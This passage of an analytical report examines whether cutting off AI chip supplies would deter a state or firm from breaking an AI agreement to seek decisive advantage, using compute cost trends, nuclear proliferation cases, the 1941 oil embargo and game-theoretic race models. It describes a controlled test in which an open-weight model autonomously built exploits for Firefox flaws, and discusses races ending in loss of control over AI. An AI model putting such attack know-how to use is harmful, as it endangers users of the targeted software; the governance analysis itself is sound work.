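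The cost of running a model of a given ability falls quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests over time. It fell 13-fold a year on average. A score of 75 per cent on a difficult science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and, less than 18 months later, a 725th of that. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at about 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

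A violator without new chips would get only part of this saving. The average dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49 per cent more performance each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Li's figures suggest that newer chips also run about 1.8 times as many agents for the same raw computing power. If both gains come from new hardware, they account for a factor of about 2.6, which leaves a factor of five for everything else. Some of that remainder probably comes from competition between sellers, since Roodman and Bye suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until others can match it. Competition of this kind lowers prices by reducing profit margins, which would save a violator nothing.

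After a year, better methods might let the violator run several times as many copies of its AI on the same chips, while perhaps a tenth of the chips would wear out. That helps with a task of fixed size, such as designing a particular weapon, but it helps less against rivals that are making the same savings and also buying new chips. Many of the savings come from training smaller models to match larger ones, and that training would use some of the violator's chips.

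Some tasks need few copies of a model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, broke into six versions of Firefox, a web browser with more than 200 million users. It worked on its own, at a cost of around $1,000 per version. The model studied developers' repairs that had not yet reached users, worked out which flaws they fixed, and built attacks on those flaws.

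Output from Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million tokens, so $1,000 buys 250 million tokens. In the less efficient case above, the training cluster processes 50 billion tokens a day, enough for about 200 such attacks, so a cyber campaign would not have to wait for new chips.

Shutting down a country's power grid is still much harder than breaking into a browser with a known flaw. The attacker would have to find undiscovered flaws in many different systems, stay hidden inside those systems and exploit all the flaws before the defenders reacted. The test also shows that an attacker can do a lot without the best available model, since Epoch AI ranks GLM 5.3 about six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability. But the bidder's rivals would have had models at least as good for some time, and could have used them to repair the same flaws.

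Weapons design might also need relatively few copies of the model, because a good idea does not get better when more copies have it. If the model could design a better missile defence or a way to find submarines, a few thousand copies working for several months might be enough. Building and testing the weapon would still take time, but the bidder would not need the chip sellers for that.

Sastry and colleagues warn that compute governance may miss specialised military AI, because some dangerous systems need little computing power. They recommend excluding small-scale computing from such controls. If the bidder used its large model to design small models that ran on ordinary processors in drones or sensors, losing its supply of data-centre chips would do little to stop it from using those small models.

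### Could the winner get chips some other way?

A bidder might rent the chips it needs. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading companies, so in principle there is plenty to rent. But once inspectors had exposed the bid, foreign operators could close the bidder's accounts. If it hid behind front companies, it would have to trust someone else's data centre with the most valuable model in the world.

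A government could more easily take over the chips inside its own borders. This would help the United States far more than any other country. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. On Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading American developers were using the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is about 190 times the cluster in the example, so an American government that took over those chips would hardly need new ones for some time.

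China has fewer chips to take over. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States. The Chinese figure is much higher than the 1.12 million frontier chips in the estimate cited earlier, mainly because it includes weaker chips. CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether a country can gather enough chips in one place for a frontier training run, and it thinks China can.

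That is a good argument about training, but it does not apply to running the finished model. Copies of a model can run with little communication between them, so a government can spread them across every data centre in the country. The country's total number of chips then matters a great deal. A state could have enough chips in one place to train the best model, yet run far fewer copies of it than a rival that stole the model and had more chips overall.

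Epoch AI estimates that a new gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and the builder still has to find chips to put in it. China could fill some of the space with its own chips, but Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. Advanced AI might help a winner design better chips or improve its factories, but probably not quickly enough to replace the next year's deliveries.

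The winner might instead force the sellers to resume deliveries, with the difficulties described earlier, or seize chips or factories abroad. Taiwan's chip factories are the most obvious target, but they rely on foreign machines and materials, so an invader might be unable to keep them running.

A winner could therefore probably get more computing power than it had in its training cluster. Unless it was the United States, it would struggle to get as much as its rivals had without buying new chips or taking them by force.

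### When does the need for chips deter a bid?

The original calculation assumed that a successful bidder escaped the penalty. Suppose instead that it still suffers a share *b* of it, from 0 if it no longer needs the sellers' chips to 1 if it loses as much as a failed bidder would. The expected value of a bid is then

*s*(*W* − *bpL*) − (1 − *s*)*pL*,

and the threat deters while

*s* ≤ *pL*/[*W* + *pL*(1 − *b*)].

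With *L* at 100, *p* at 0.8 and *W* at 400, the threshold is 16.7 per cent when *b* is 0 and only 20 per cent when *b* is 1, as before. A leader who expects a 30 per cent chance of success will bid in either case.

A shortage of chips can still deter the bid if it makes victory less likely. If it cuts the leader's chance of winning from 30 to 15 per cent, the bid is no longer worth making, even if a winner would escape the penalty altogether.

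| Effect of needing new chips | Chance of success | Highest chance at which the threat deters | Expected value of the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 16.7% | +64 |
| Winner suffers half the penalty | 30% | 18.2% | +52 |
| Winner suffers the whole penalty | 30% | 20.0% | +40 |
| Chance of success halves | 15% | 16.7% | −8 |

A winner might lose more from a cut-off than a failed bidder would, making *b* greater than 1, because a chip is worth more to an actor with an extraordinary model to run on it. But in the example, *b* would need to reach about 2.7 before the threat deterred a leader with a 30 per cent chance of success. An actor that valued new chips so highly would also have a strong reason to use its new power to get them.

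The reply therefore works best when losing chips can prevent the victory itself. Cutting off supply then deters by denial as well as by punishment. But the cut-off has to be what makes the bid fail. A bidder with too few chips to win would fail even if no one threatened its supply, and one that already had enough might win before the cut-off took effect.

Suppose a leader's 30 per cent chance of winning is split evenly, with 15 per cent in the first year and 15 per cent later. In the timetable worked out earlier, deliveries stop after seven months, and the violator still has 60 per cent of its rival's computing power in month 13, so the cut-off would do little to prevent an early victory. If it ruled out a later victory, it would halve the leader's chance of success and deter the bid. But if he thought nearly all of his chance lay in the first year, he would go ahead.

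For the larger prize, halving the chance of success would not be nearly enough to deter a bid. With *W* at 4,000, the cut-off would have to reduce the leader's estimated chance of success from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent. A plan to dominate the world's economy with AI labour might be that vulnerable because it would need so many new chips, but a plan that relied on cyberattacks would not be.

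The threat also gives the bidder a reason to hurry if it expects its chances to fade once deliveries stop. It might skip safety tests or attack before its weapons are ready. If hurrying raised its chance of winning in the first year from 15 to 18 per cent, the bid would again be worth making.

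## Have threatened supply cuts stopped states from seeking decisive weapons?

No government has yet had to choose between its chip supply and a bid for decisive advantage. The closest precedents are cases in which a supplier or protector threatened to cut off a state that wanted nuclear weapons. Such threats worked fairly well when the state depended on the country making them, but badly when it needed little from abroad or expected punishment whatever it did.

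### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s because it doubted that American troops would stay to defend it against the North. It arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, a bomb material, from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to withhold financing for South Korea's nuclear power stations and to reconsider the alliance. South Korea cancelled the purchase in 1976.

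Taiwan wanted a bomb for protection against China, which had tested its own in 1964. Taiwan promised in 1976, under American pressure, to give up plutonium extraction, but it continued some of the work in secret. In 1988 a senior scientist defected, and the United States made Taiwan shut down its research reactor.

Both wanted the bomb for security, and the United States threatened to take away more security than a bomb could provide. A South Korea with a few warheads and no ally would probably have been in more danger than before. Building the bomb would not have let either escape the penalty. A threat to stop selling chips is much weaker, unless the seller also protects the buyer.

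### Why sanctions look less effective than the threat of them

The political scientist Nicholas Miller thinks these two cases are part of a wider pattern. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he argues that laws Congress passed in the late 1970s made American sanctions against would-be nuclear powers credible, so leaders whose countries rely on the United States for trade, aid or protection hesitate to start a weapons programme. The states that start one anyway mostly have little to lose, so the sanctions imposed on them tend to fail.

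Suppose 20 states are tempted to seek decisive weapons. Fifteen of them depend on the United States and drop the idea under threat of sanctions, and sanctions stop one of the five that go ahead. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of 20 per cent, but the threat and the sanctions together stopped 16 of the 20 states, or 80 per cent.

Miller tested the argument with a statistical analysis of countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s the threat of sanctions had deterred dependent states from starting nuclear weapons programmes, but sanctions had failed to halt programmes already under way. According to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile, nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did in the decades that followed.

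Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, finds that imposed sanctions succeeded in three of 22 cases, or about 14 per cent. They can still work on a state that did not expect them. South Korea and Taiwan had both started their nuclear weapons programmes before Congress acted, so neither had planned for the penalty. Miller's thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that the state must also depend on American support, since unexpected sanctions do little to a country that can manage without it.

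This is the best historical support for supply denial. It suggests that many buyers who rely on foreign chips would never start tampering if sellers had committed to the penalty beforehand, perhaps in law. But it also suggests that those who tampered anyway would be the ones the penalty hurt least. Another of Miller's studies found that a civilian nuclear power programme makes a parallel weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more damaging. Similarly, a country with a large commercial AI industry would have more to lose from a cut-off than one that kept its chips for a military project.

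### What Miller's critics say

*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) collects four reviews of Miller's book, along with his reply. The reviewers mostly accept that the threat of sanctions matters but question how much of the decline in new programmes it explains.

Other barriers went up at about the same time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and the main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s to restrict their sales. Miller replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty already existed. Since the late 1970s, no country firmly aligned with the United States has started a programme, while several others have. Export controls don't explain that difference, because they should have held back America's friends and enemies alike.

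The United States already protected South Korea and Taiwan before the 1970s, yet both started nuclear weapons programmes. The timing therefore supports Miller's explanation over the view that American allies held back because they were protected, though it doesn't rule out other changes in the same years.

A harder problem, raised by reviewer Julia Macdonald, is that Miller mostly infers leaders' views of the threat from their actions. Taiwan may have fully believed the American threat and carried on because it thought it could hide the work. Miller concedes that he would have liked more documents from inside these governments.

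There are also very few cases, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* warns that adding or reclassifying a handful of events can change the findings of such studies. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that the United States had not had to sanction a partner government for seeking the bomb since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. Miller's theory predicts this, but it could also have happened because no partner was seriously tempted.

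### Pakistan and North Korea

Pakistan began its nuclear weapons programme in 1972, the year after India defeated it in a war and helped its eastern half break away. It wanted a bomb to deter India, which tested one in 1974. The United States imposed sanctions in the late 1970s but waived them after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army. It then supplied military aid for most of the 1980s while the programme continued. The United States cut off the aid in 1990, when the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Pakistan could already build a bomb.

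Pakistan tested its weapons in 1998 and suffered further sanctions, but the United States lifted most of them in 2001, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Pakistan's isolation was therefore intermittent, and its leaders could reasonably count on becoming useful again. Jayita Sarkar, another of the reviewers, argues that such exceptions make American policy look selective. Miller replies that the policy was still much stricter than before 1964. Both can be right, but a state deciding whether to cheat will care more about the exceptions. A chip seller might also want a violator's help with something more urgent, which would lower the chance *p* that the seller carries out the penalty.

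North Korea accepted a much longer isolation. It faced a stronger American and South Korean alliance across its border, and a bomb could protect it from invasion. It also prepared for supply cuts from the start. According to *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018), the country chose a reactor that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water, to minimize its dependence on foreign suppliers.

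In the early 1990s, inspectors found that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it admitted. Peh and Park defend the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* because its inspections exposed this violation. Punishing the violation was harder than detecting it. The United States sought sanctions at the United Nations and considered bombing the reactor, but China feared that strong sanctions would bring down the regime and send refugees across the border. In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil, two power reactors and better relations.

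Neither side fully kept the bargain. The United States delivered the oil late and lifted few sanctions, while North Korea secretly bought technology for enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. The deal collapsed in 2002. The United States stopped the oil shipments, and North Korea left the treaty and restarted its reactor. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and had tested six by the end of 2017, when American intelligence thought it might have as many as 60 weapons.

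North Korea's leaders were willing to let the population suffer under sanctions, and a government planning a bid for decisive advantage might do the same. But the case is limited evidence about supply cuts, because the United Nations imposed sanctions only after the country's first nuclear test, and China greatly increased its trade with North Korea between 2006 and 2014. Nobody knows how the regime would have responded to a complete cut-off in 1993.

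Accounts differ on what produced the one success, North Korea's 1994 freeze. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, said sanctions had done a great deal to bring North Korea to the decision. Miller and Narang give more credit to American inducements, and note that North Korea accepted its tightest restrictions when these were largest.

### What governments did after they caught violators

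Roberts returned to Iklé's question of what should follow detection and found few cases in which a violator had gone back to compliance without a change of regime. He focused mostly on Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and for several years it supported the inspectors it had sent. Then some of its permanent members wanted to resume the oil trade. By early 1998 Iraq had divided the Council enough to prevent military action, and two years after inspections broke down, the new inspection body had still not sent anyone into Iraq.

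The response to India's and Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 was weaker still. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on the restraint they wanted from the two countries, but the United States found little or no support for economic penalties.

Roberts also describes how disputes over evidence hindered punishment. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and South-East Asia, but failed to convince its own friends. Some became slow to believe later accusations, though he suspects that others found it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in the punishment. A broken seal on an AI chip would be easier to show to an ally than a secret intelligence report, but the ally could still ask who broke it and whether the owner intended it.

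Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the Gulf War, as CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019) points out. Defeat, inspections and sanctions had together achieved more than outsiders could see in 2001. Iraq gained very little from disarming, since the sanctions stayed in place and the United States invaded in 2003.

### Iran and the promise behind the threat

This matters because, as Miller explains in the CNAS commentary, a threat of sanctions deters only if the target believes it can avoid them by behaving well. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later a NATO air campaign helped to overthrow its leader. North Korea is widely thought to have learned from this that surrendering a nuclear programme does not protect a regime, a lesson described in Modern Diplomacy's *After Hwasong-20, Washington Needs a New North Korea Strategy* (2026).

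American sanctions had little effect on Iran's nuclear programme from the 1980s onwards, because Iran no longer depended on the United States. Broader international sanctions hurt it more than it had expected, and in 2015 it accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for relief. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, although Iran was complying. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, not far short of weapons grade. This brought Iran close to a bomb and gave it bargaining power, without the full consequences of building one.

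In *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine* (April 2024), Miller warned that sanctions were losing force as states learned to insulate their economies. He thought Iran might try to build a bomb within a few years, betting that the United States and Israel would not go to war to prevent it. Israel attacked Iran in 2025 and again in 2026. According to 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026), it was still unclear in June 2026 whether this had stopped Iran or only delayed it. The article attributes the failure of the Iraqi, Syrian and Iranian programmes to Israel's readiness to fight. If that is right, economic pressure deserves less of the credit, at least in these three cases.

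The earlier formula can include an unreliable promise. Let *r* be the chance that an actor loses its supply even if it complies, and measure the prize *W* against compliance with supply intact. Complying is then worth −*rL*, and the threat deters a bid only while

*s* ≤ (*p* − *r*)*L*/(*W* + *pL*).

With *W* at 400, *L* at 100 and *p* at 0.8, the threshold is 16.7 per cent if complying carries no risk of losing supply. It falls to 8.3 per cent if *r* is 0.4 and to 4.2 per cent if *r* is 0.6. When *r* reaches 0.8, the actor is as likely to lose its supply by complying as by bidding, so the threat deters nobody who sees any chance of success. Sellers can therefore weaken the threat, without reducing the penalty, by giving buyers reason to think they will be cut off even if they comply.

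### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

Supply cuts can also lead a state to gamble sooner. By 1941 Japan had been at war in China for four years and was buying around 80 per cent of its oil from the United States. President Roosevelt had restricted sales of aviation fuel and scrap metal but still allowed most oil exports. On 24 July he explained that Japan would probably have gone into the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, a year earlier if the United States had cut off the oil.

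Two days later he froze Japan's assets in the United States because Japanese troops were moving into southern Indochina. American officials withheld the money Japan needed to buy oil, and Britain and the Dutch took similar measures. Within weeks almost all deliveries had stopped. The United States wanted Japan to withdraw from Indochina and ultimately from China, which the Japanese army refused to do.

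At the end of July the chief of the naval staff, Nagano Osami, told the emperor that Japan's oil would last two years, or a year and a half in wartime. Every month of negotiation used up fuel that the navy would need if the talks failed, and American shipyards were building a much larger fleet. Japan's leaders hoped to seize the oilfields of the Indies, win a series of quick victories and persuade the Americans to accept a Japanese empire in Asia. They did not expect to conquer the United States. Japan attacked in December and captured the oilfields within months, but American submarines later sank many of the tankers carrying the oil home, and Japan surrendered in 1945.

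Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended a complete embargo. Irvine Anderson argued that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through and that officials turned the freeze into a total ban. Waldo Heinrichs thought Roosevelt intended the total ban, partly to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union.

They also disagree about how much the embargo mattered. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that Japan went to war because it expected its trade to collapse. Michael Barnhart puts more weight on the army's much older ambition to make Japan self-sufficient, which required conquest. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, the government resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. The embargo may therefore have had more effect on when Japan went to war than on whether it did.

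Even on that reading, the case illustrates the risk of carrying out the threat too early. While Japan was still receiving oil, it risked losing that supply by attacking. After the cutoff, it could recover the supply only by giving in or fighting, and its chances in a war were getting worse.

An actor that expected to lose its chips would face a similar choice. Suppose it gives a bid a 30 per cent chance of success now and 10 per cent in a year. If the threshold for bidding is 16.7 per cent, it will bid now but not later. An actor that trusted the sellers to keep supplying it would not expect its chances to fall this way, so it could wait.

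Using chips does not consume them the way burning oil does, but a violator whose supply is cut off still falls behind. In the earlier example, it has 13 per cent of its rival's computing power after two years. That gives it at least as strong a reason to act quickly as Nagano had, when Japan's fuel would have lasted two years in peacetime. An agreement that also stopped rivals from adding chips would remove most of this pressure, but nothing could have stopped Japan's navy from using up its oil.

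### How closely a bid resembles these cases

North Korea's nuclear weapons probably made its regime safer, but the country is still poor, under sanctions and weaker than its enemies. Pakistan still has India as a neighbor and rival. Nuclear weapons did not end these rivalries or free their owners from economic pressure, so the states that built them accepted a lasting penalty for a limited gain. A decisive strategic advantage would be worth far more and might let a state end the penalty, which makes a bid for it more tempting than nuclear weapons were for these states.

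A bid for decisive advantage through AI would also be much less certain to work than a nuclear weapons programme. Miller and Narang count about 30 states that began nuclear weapons programmes, ten of which succeeded. The later states knew that the technology existed, whereas nobody has yet shown that AI can deliver a decisive advantage.

The motives differ as well. North Korea and Pakistan feared for their survival, and even Japan wanted an Asian empire rather than control of the world. Leaders may put up with more hardship to avoid destruction than to gain supremacy. This difference shrinks if a leader believes a rival is about to win, because a bid then looks like self-defence too.

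The other large difference is how long the equipment stays useful. North Korea finished its reactor in the mid-1980s, froze it for eight years under the agreement with the United States, then restarted it and used it to make plutonium for bombs. A cluster of AI chips would lose its competitive value much sooner. If a rival doubled its computing power every nine months, a cluster that began as its equal would have less than a thousandth of the rival's power after eight years, even if none of its chips failed. A bidder without new chips would therefore have to win quickly, whereas a state can build a bomb slowly on old equipment during an embargo.

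## Would fear of a dangerous race deter where lost chips do not?

Breaking an AI agreement could start a race in which both sides neglect safety, and even the winner might lose control of its own AI. A side that gained a decisive advantage might avoid losing its chip supply, but it would still suffer from such a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie model this kind of deterrence in an appendix to their 2025 report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, a design for chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has computed or block forbidden work. Their model treats the race itself as the penalty and does not include lost chip supply.

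Two rival blocs each either keep an agreement or secretly defect from it. When one discovers that the other has defected, the agreement collapses and both race. One side then wins a dominant position, unless a catastrophe such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI ruins both. The model has four terms:

- U(C) is the value of keeping the agreement, which the authors set at 1.
- U(W) is the value of winning the race. At 1.5, a state values dominance half as much again as the existing balance of power.
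- P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe.
- P(W|D) is the first defector's chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs.

Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The first defector gains something only if the race avoids catastrophe and it also wins, so defecting has an expected value of

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D).

Compliance is worth 1 for certain. Neither side gains by defecting first as long as the product is below 1, which means

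P(W|D) < 1 / [U(W) × (1 − P(doom))].

Aarne and Petrie work through a case where U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1. A defector would then need to think its probability of winning was at least 1/1.35, or 0.74. They expect the real probability to be closer to 0.5, because quick detection would let the other side start racing almost at once. But if U(W) is 2, the required probability falls to 0.56, only slightly better than even odds.

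### How much of this is fear of catastrophe?

Fear of catastrophe adds little to the deterrence in the main case. If the race carried no risk of catastrophe, the limit would still be 0.67, because a defector that lost the race would lose everything it had. A 10 per cent chance of catastrophe raises the limit by only seven percentage points.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Limit with no risk of catastrophe | With 10% risk | With 25% risk | With 50% risk |
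|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 67% | 74% | 89% | Always stable |
| 2 | 50% | 56% | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 28% | 33% | 50% |
| 10 | 10% | 11% | 13% | 20% |

The value of winning, U(W), matters much more. Aarne and Petrie reason that U(W) would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their quantity, and near 1 for a state content with its present position. They chose 1.5 as a compromise. That may suit an average government, but one tempted to bid for decisive advantage is likely to value winning more. At a U(W) of 4, an equal rival that expected inspectors to catch it immediately would still defect unless it put the risk of catastrophe above 50 per cent.

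The 10 per cent figure for P(doom) comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raised the 5 per cent to 10 because an uncontrolled race should be more dangerous than AI development in general, and because a catastrophe need not kill everyone.

Some researchers now give higher estimates. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports one for the next decade. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. But even if every leader accepted an estimate of 25 per cent, the limit at a U(W) of 4 would rise only from 28 to 33 per cent.

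The model also assumes that the agreement removes the risk completely. If AI development under the agreement still carried a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, compliance would be worth 0.95, and the limit in the main case would fall from 0.74 to 0.70. Making AI development under the agreement safer therefore helps the agreement last. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds the same in its own example, where cooperation remains possible until month 25.5 instead of month 18.9 if both countries commit to equal safety research.

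### When would no odds of winning be good enough?

A sufficiently dangerous race would deter even a defector that was certain to win it. Supply denial can't do this if the winner escapes the penalty. The appendix puts the point at which it happens in the wrong place, however. It says that cooperation is stable whatever the odds once P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), but a defector certain to win has a P(W|D) of 1, and the inequality then gives

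P(doom) > 1 − 1/U(W).

The two formulas agree only when U(W) is 2. At 1.5, the main case, the appendix gives a threshold of 67 per cent, but the correct one is 33 per cent, so the appendix understates how stable an agreement would be. The mistake is more serious at 4, where the appendix gives 25 per cent and the inequality gives 75 per cent. With a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, the appendix's rule would class that agreement as stable, although a state with more than a 36 per cent chance of winning would gain by breaking it. The limits of 0.74 and 0.56 come from the inequality, so the mistake does not affect them.

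A separate model in the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) leads to the corrected formula. The model assumes that a side that builds superintelligence while the other pauses is sure to be first. Mutual restraint can then hold once P(doom) exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the loss from catastrophe, both measured against a pause. In Aarne and Petrie's units, W is U(W) − 1 and D is 1, so the threshold is 1 − 1/U(W).

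The essay answers a commentator who argued that deterrence, which works for nuclear weapons, would fail for advanced AI unless P(doom) was "well north of 50%". His reason was that a state can build a bomb without using it, whereas on the view he was criticising, building such an AI and "firing" it are the same act. The essay replies that the threshold is 50 per cent only if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, 10 per cent is enough. That is correct, but a ratio of nine to one corresponds to a U(W) of about 1.11, which describes a state with little appetite for dominance.

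### Lost chips as a handicap in the race

In the model, supply denial can lower P(W|D), since a defector that cannot buy chips is less likely to win the race that follows. Suppose its chance of winning would be 0.80 with a normal supply. In the main case, defecting is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.80 = 1.08, and the agreement fails. If the cut-off lowers that chance to 0.70, defecting is worth 0.945 and the agreement holds.

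A ten-point reduction can therefore deter an actor who is close to the limit, but not one with a U(W) of 2, for whom defecting at 0.70 is still worth 1.26.

The cut-off also does little, as before, against a defector that expects to win within the first year.

### Is losing really as bad as catastrophe?

Aarne and Petrie concede that treating the two as equally bad is unrealistic, since states would probably rather lose to other humans than have AI destroy them. If losing is worth *l* instead of 0, the condition becomes

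(1 − P(doom)) × [P(W|D) × U(W) + (1 − P(W|D)) × *l*] < 1.

Setting *l* to 0.3 lowers the limit in the main case from 0.74 to 0.68. Setting it to 0.7, which might describe a loser that keeps its territory and most of its independence, lowers the limit to 0.51. If U(W) is 2, an *l* of 0.3 lowers the limit to 0.48, so a state with an even chance of winning would defect however quickly inspectors caught it.

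A bidder that is confident of winning hardly considers what losing would be like, so the correction matters less to it than to the injured side, which may have to choose between a dangerous race and defeat.

### Would the injured side really join the race?

In Aarne and Petrie's model, a government would always race, because standing aside brings certain defeat and defeat is worth nothing. If the government instead preferred defeat to catastrophe, it might decide not to race.

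Suppose a two-sided race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, while the defector's programme alone carries a 20 per cent risk. Suppose also that U(W) is 1.5, *l* is 0.3, and the defector has a 70 per cent chance of winning a race that avoids catastrophe. The injured side stands aside, because it can expect 0.24 if it does and only 0.13 if it races. If the defector expected a race, defecting would be worth only 0.23 to it, and it would comply. But if it foresees that its rival will stand aside, defecting is worth 1.2, so it defects.

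*Agreements Have a Clock* has the same problem. With its illustrative payoffs, the country that discovers a secret advance prefers to restart its own programme. Under the risks in its underlying scenario, however, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the leading country would rather keep waiting, so no amount of monitoring can deter a violation. Safety research gradually makes a race more survivable, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. Cooperation is then possible until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

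A lower risk of catastrophe from a race does not necessarily help. In a version of the scenario where that risk is 28 per cent, the threat is credible from the beginning, but the countries gain so little from avoiding a race that they almost immediately stop being willing to pay for enough monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, they would remain willing until month 5.3.

Cutting off chip supplies has an advantage over starting a race, since sellers can stop deliveries without building more powerful AI that would endanger them too. It also suits small violations better. In Aarne and Petrie's model, any detected defection ends the agreement, but few governments would start a race over one disabled meter, and a company that knew this would have little reason to fear a race. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a violator might instead rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for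 a time.

### Leaders who think they can control the danger

The risk will hardly deter a leader who thinks it is small. At a risk of 1 per cent, the limit in the main case is 0.67, the same to two decimal places as with no risk. Even a well-informed leader could think the risk is small. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, argues that no data support the probabilities people in the AI industry give for human extinction, and an adviser who favoured a bid could make the same argument.

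*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and takes this as a sign that cooperation is feasible. Yet both are still building advanced AI, which suggests that a 10 per cent risk is not enough by itself to make people stop. They could reasonably answer that stopping on their own would not stop anyone else, so their conduct does not show what they would do under an agreement that also bound their rivals.

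A leader may also accept that a race would be dangerous but expect a large enough lead to make it safe. For a state with a U(W) of 2 and a 95 per cent chance of winning a race that carries a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe, defecting is worth 0.95, so the state complies. If it could use part of its lead for safety tests that reduced its chance of winning to 85 per cent and the risk to 20 per cent, defecting would be worth 1.36, and the state would defect.

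Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a defector could give up some of its lead to be safer, and that their model therefore overestimates how stable some agreements are. They consider this unimportant for the cases that interest them most, but it is very important for a bid for decisive advantage, because an actor making one expects a lead long enough to take precautions.

Other work suggests that the danger does depend on the size of the lead. *Uncertainty, Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that rivals who learn they are far apart compete less, whereas those who learn they are close cut safety drastically to win. Quick detection would therefore deter in two ways, because a small lead would keep the defector's chance of winning near one half and make the race more frightening. Slow detection would allow a larger lead, which would improve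 the defector's odds and reduce the danger it faces.

### The fear has to be shared

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose careful or accelerated development. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A careful country racing against an accelerating one has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than one half. Mutual care can last if

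(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*.

With *A* at 10, *B* at 2 and *x* at 0.2, accelerating alone is worth an extra 2.4. Two governments that both put *c* at 3 can agree to be careful. If one of them puts it at 1, that government accelerates.

The study assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and leaves differing perceptions for later work. Even when both governments estimate *c* at 3, each will accelerate if it expects the other to. Fear of a race can therefore help start one, unless each side can check what the other is doing.

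The same study covers repeated decisions, in which ordinary AI progress brings some return every round until advanced AI arrives. Suppose *c* is 1.4, which gives accelerating a net advantage of 1 in the final round. If each round has a 10 per cent chance of being the last, the careful strategy needs to earn only 0.11 more per round than the fast one to make up for this. At 50 per cent, it needs to earn 1 more. An agreement that works while powerful AI seems distant may therefore fail as it approaches, even if nobody becomes less afraid.

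### Chips that report and chips that refuse

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. In one, governed chips only verify what their owners have done, and the other states respond if someone breaks the rules or refuses to provide proof. In the other, the chips themselves enforce shared rules, for instance by blocking the training of any model above a certain size unless it passes safety checks. Changing the rules would require cryptographic signatures from all or most of the participating states, so no state could switch them off on its own.

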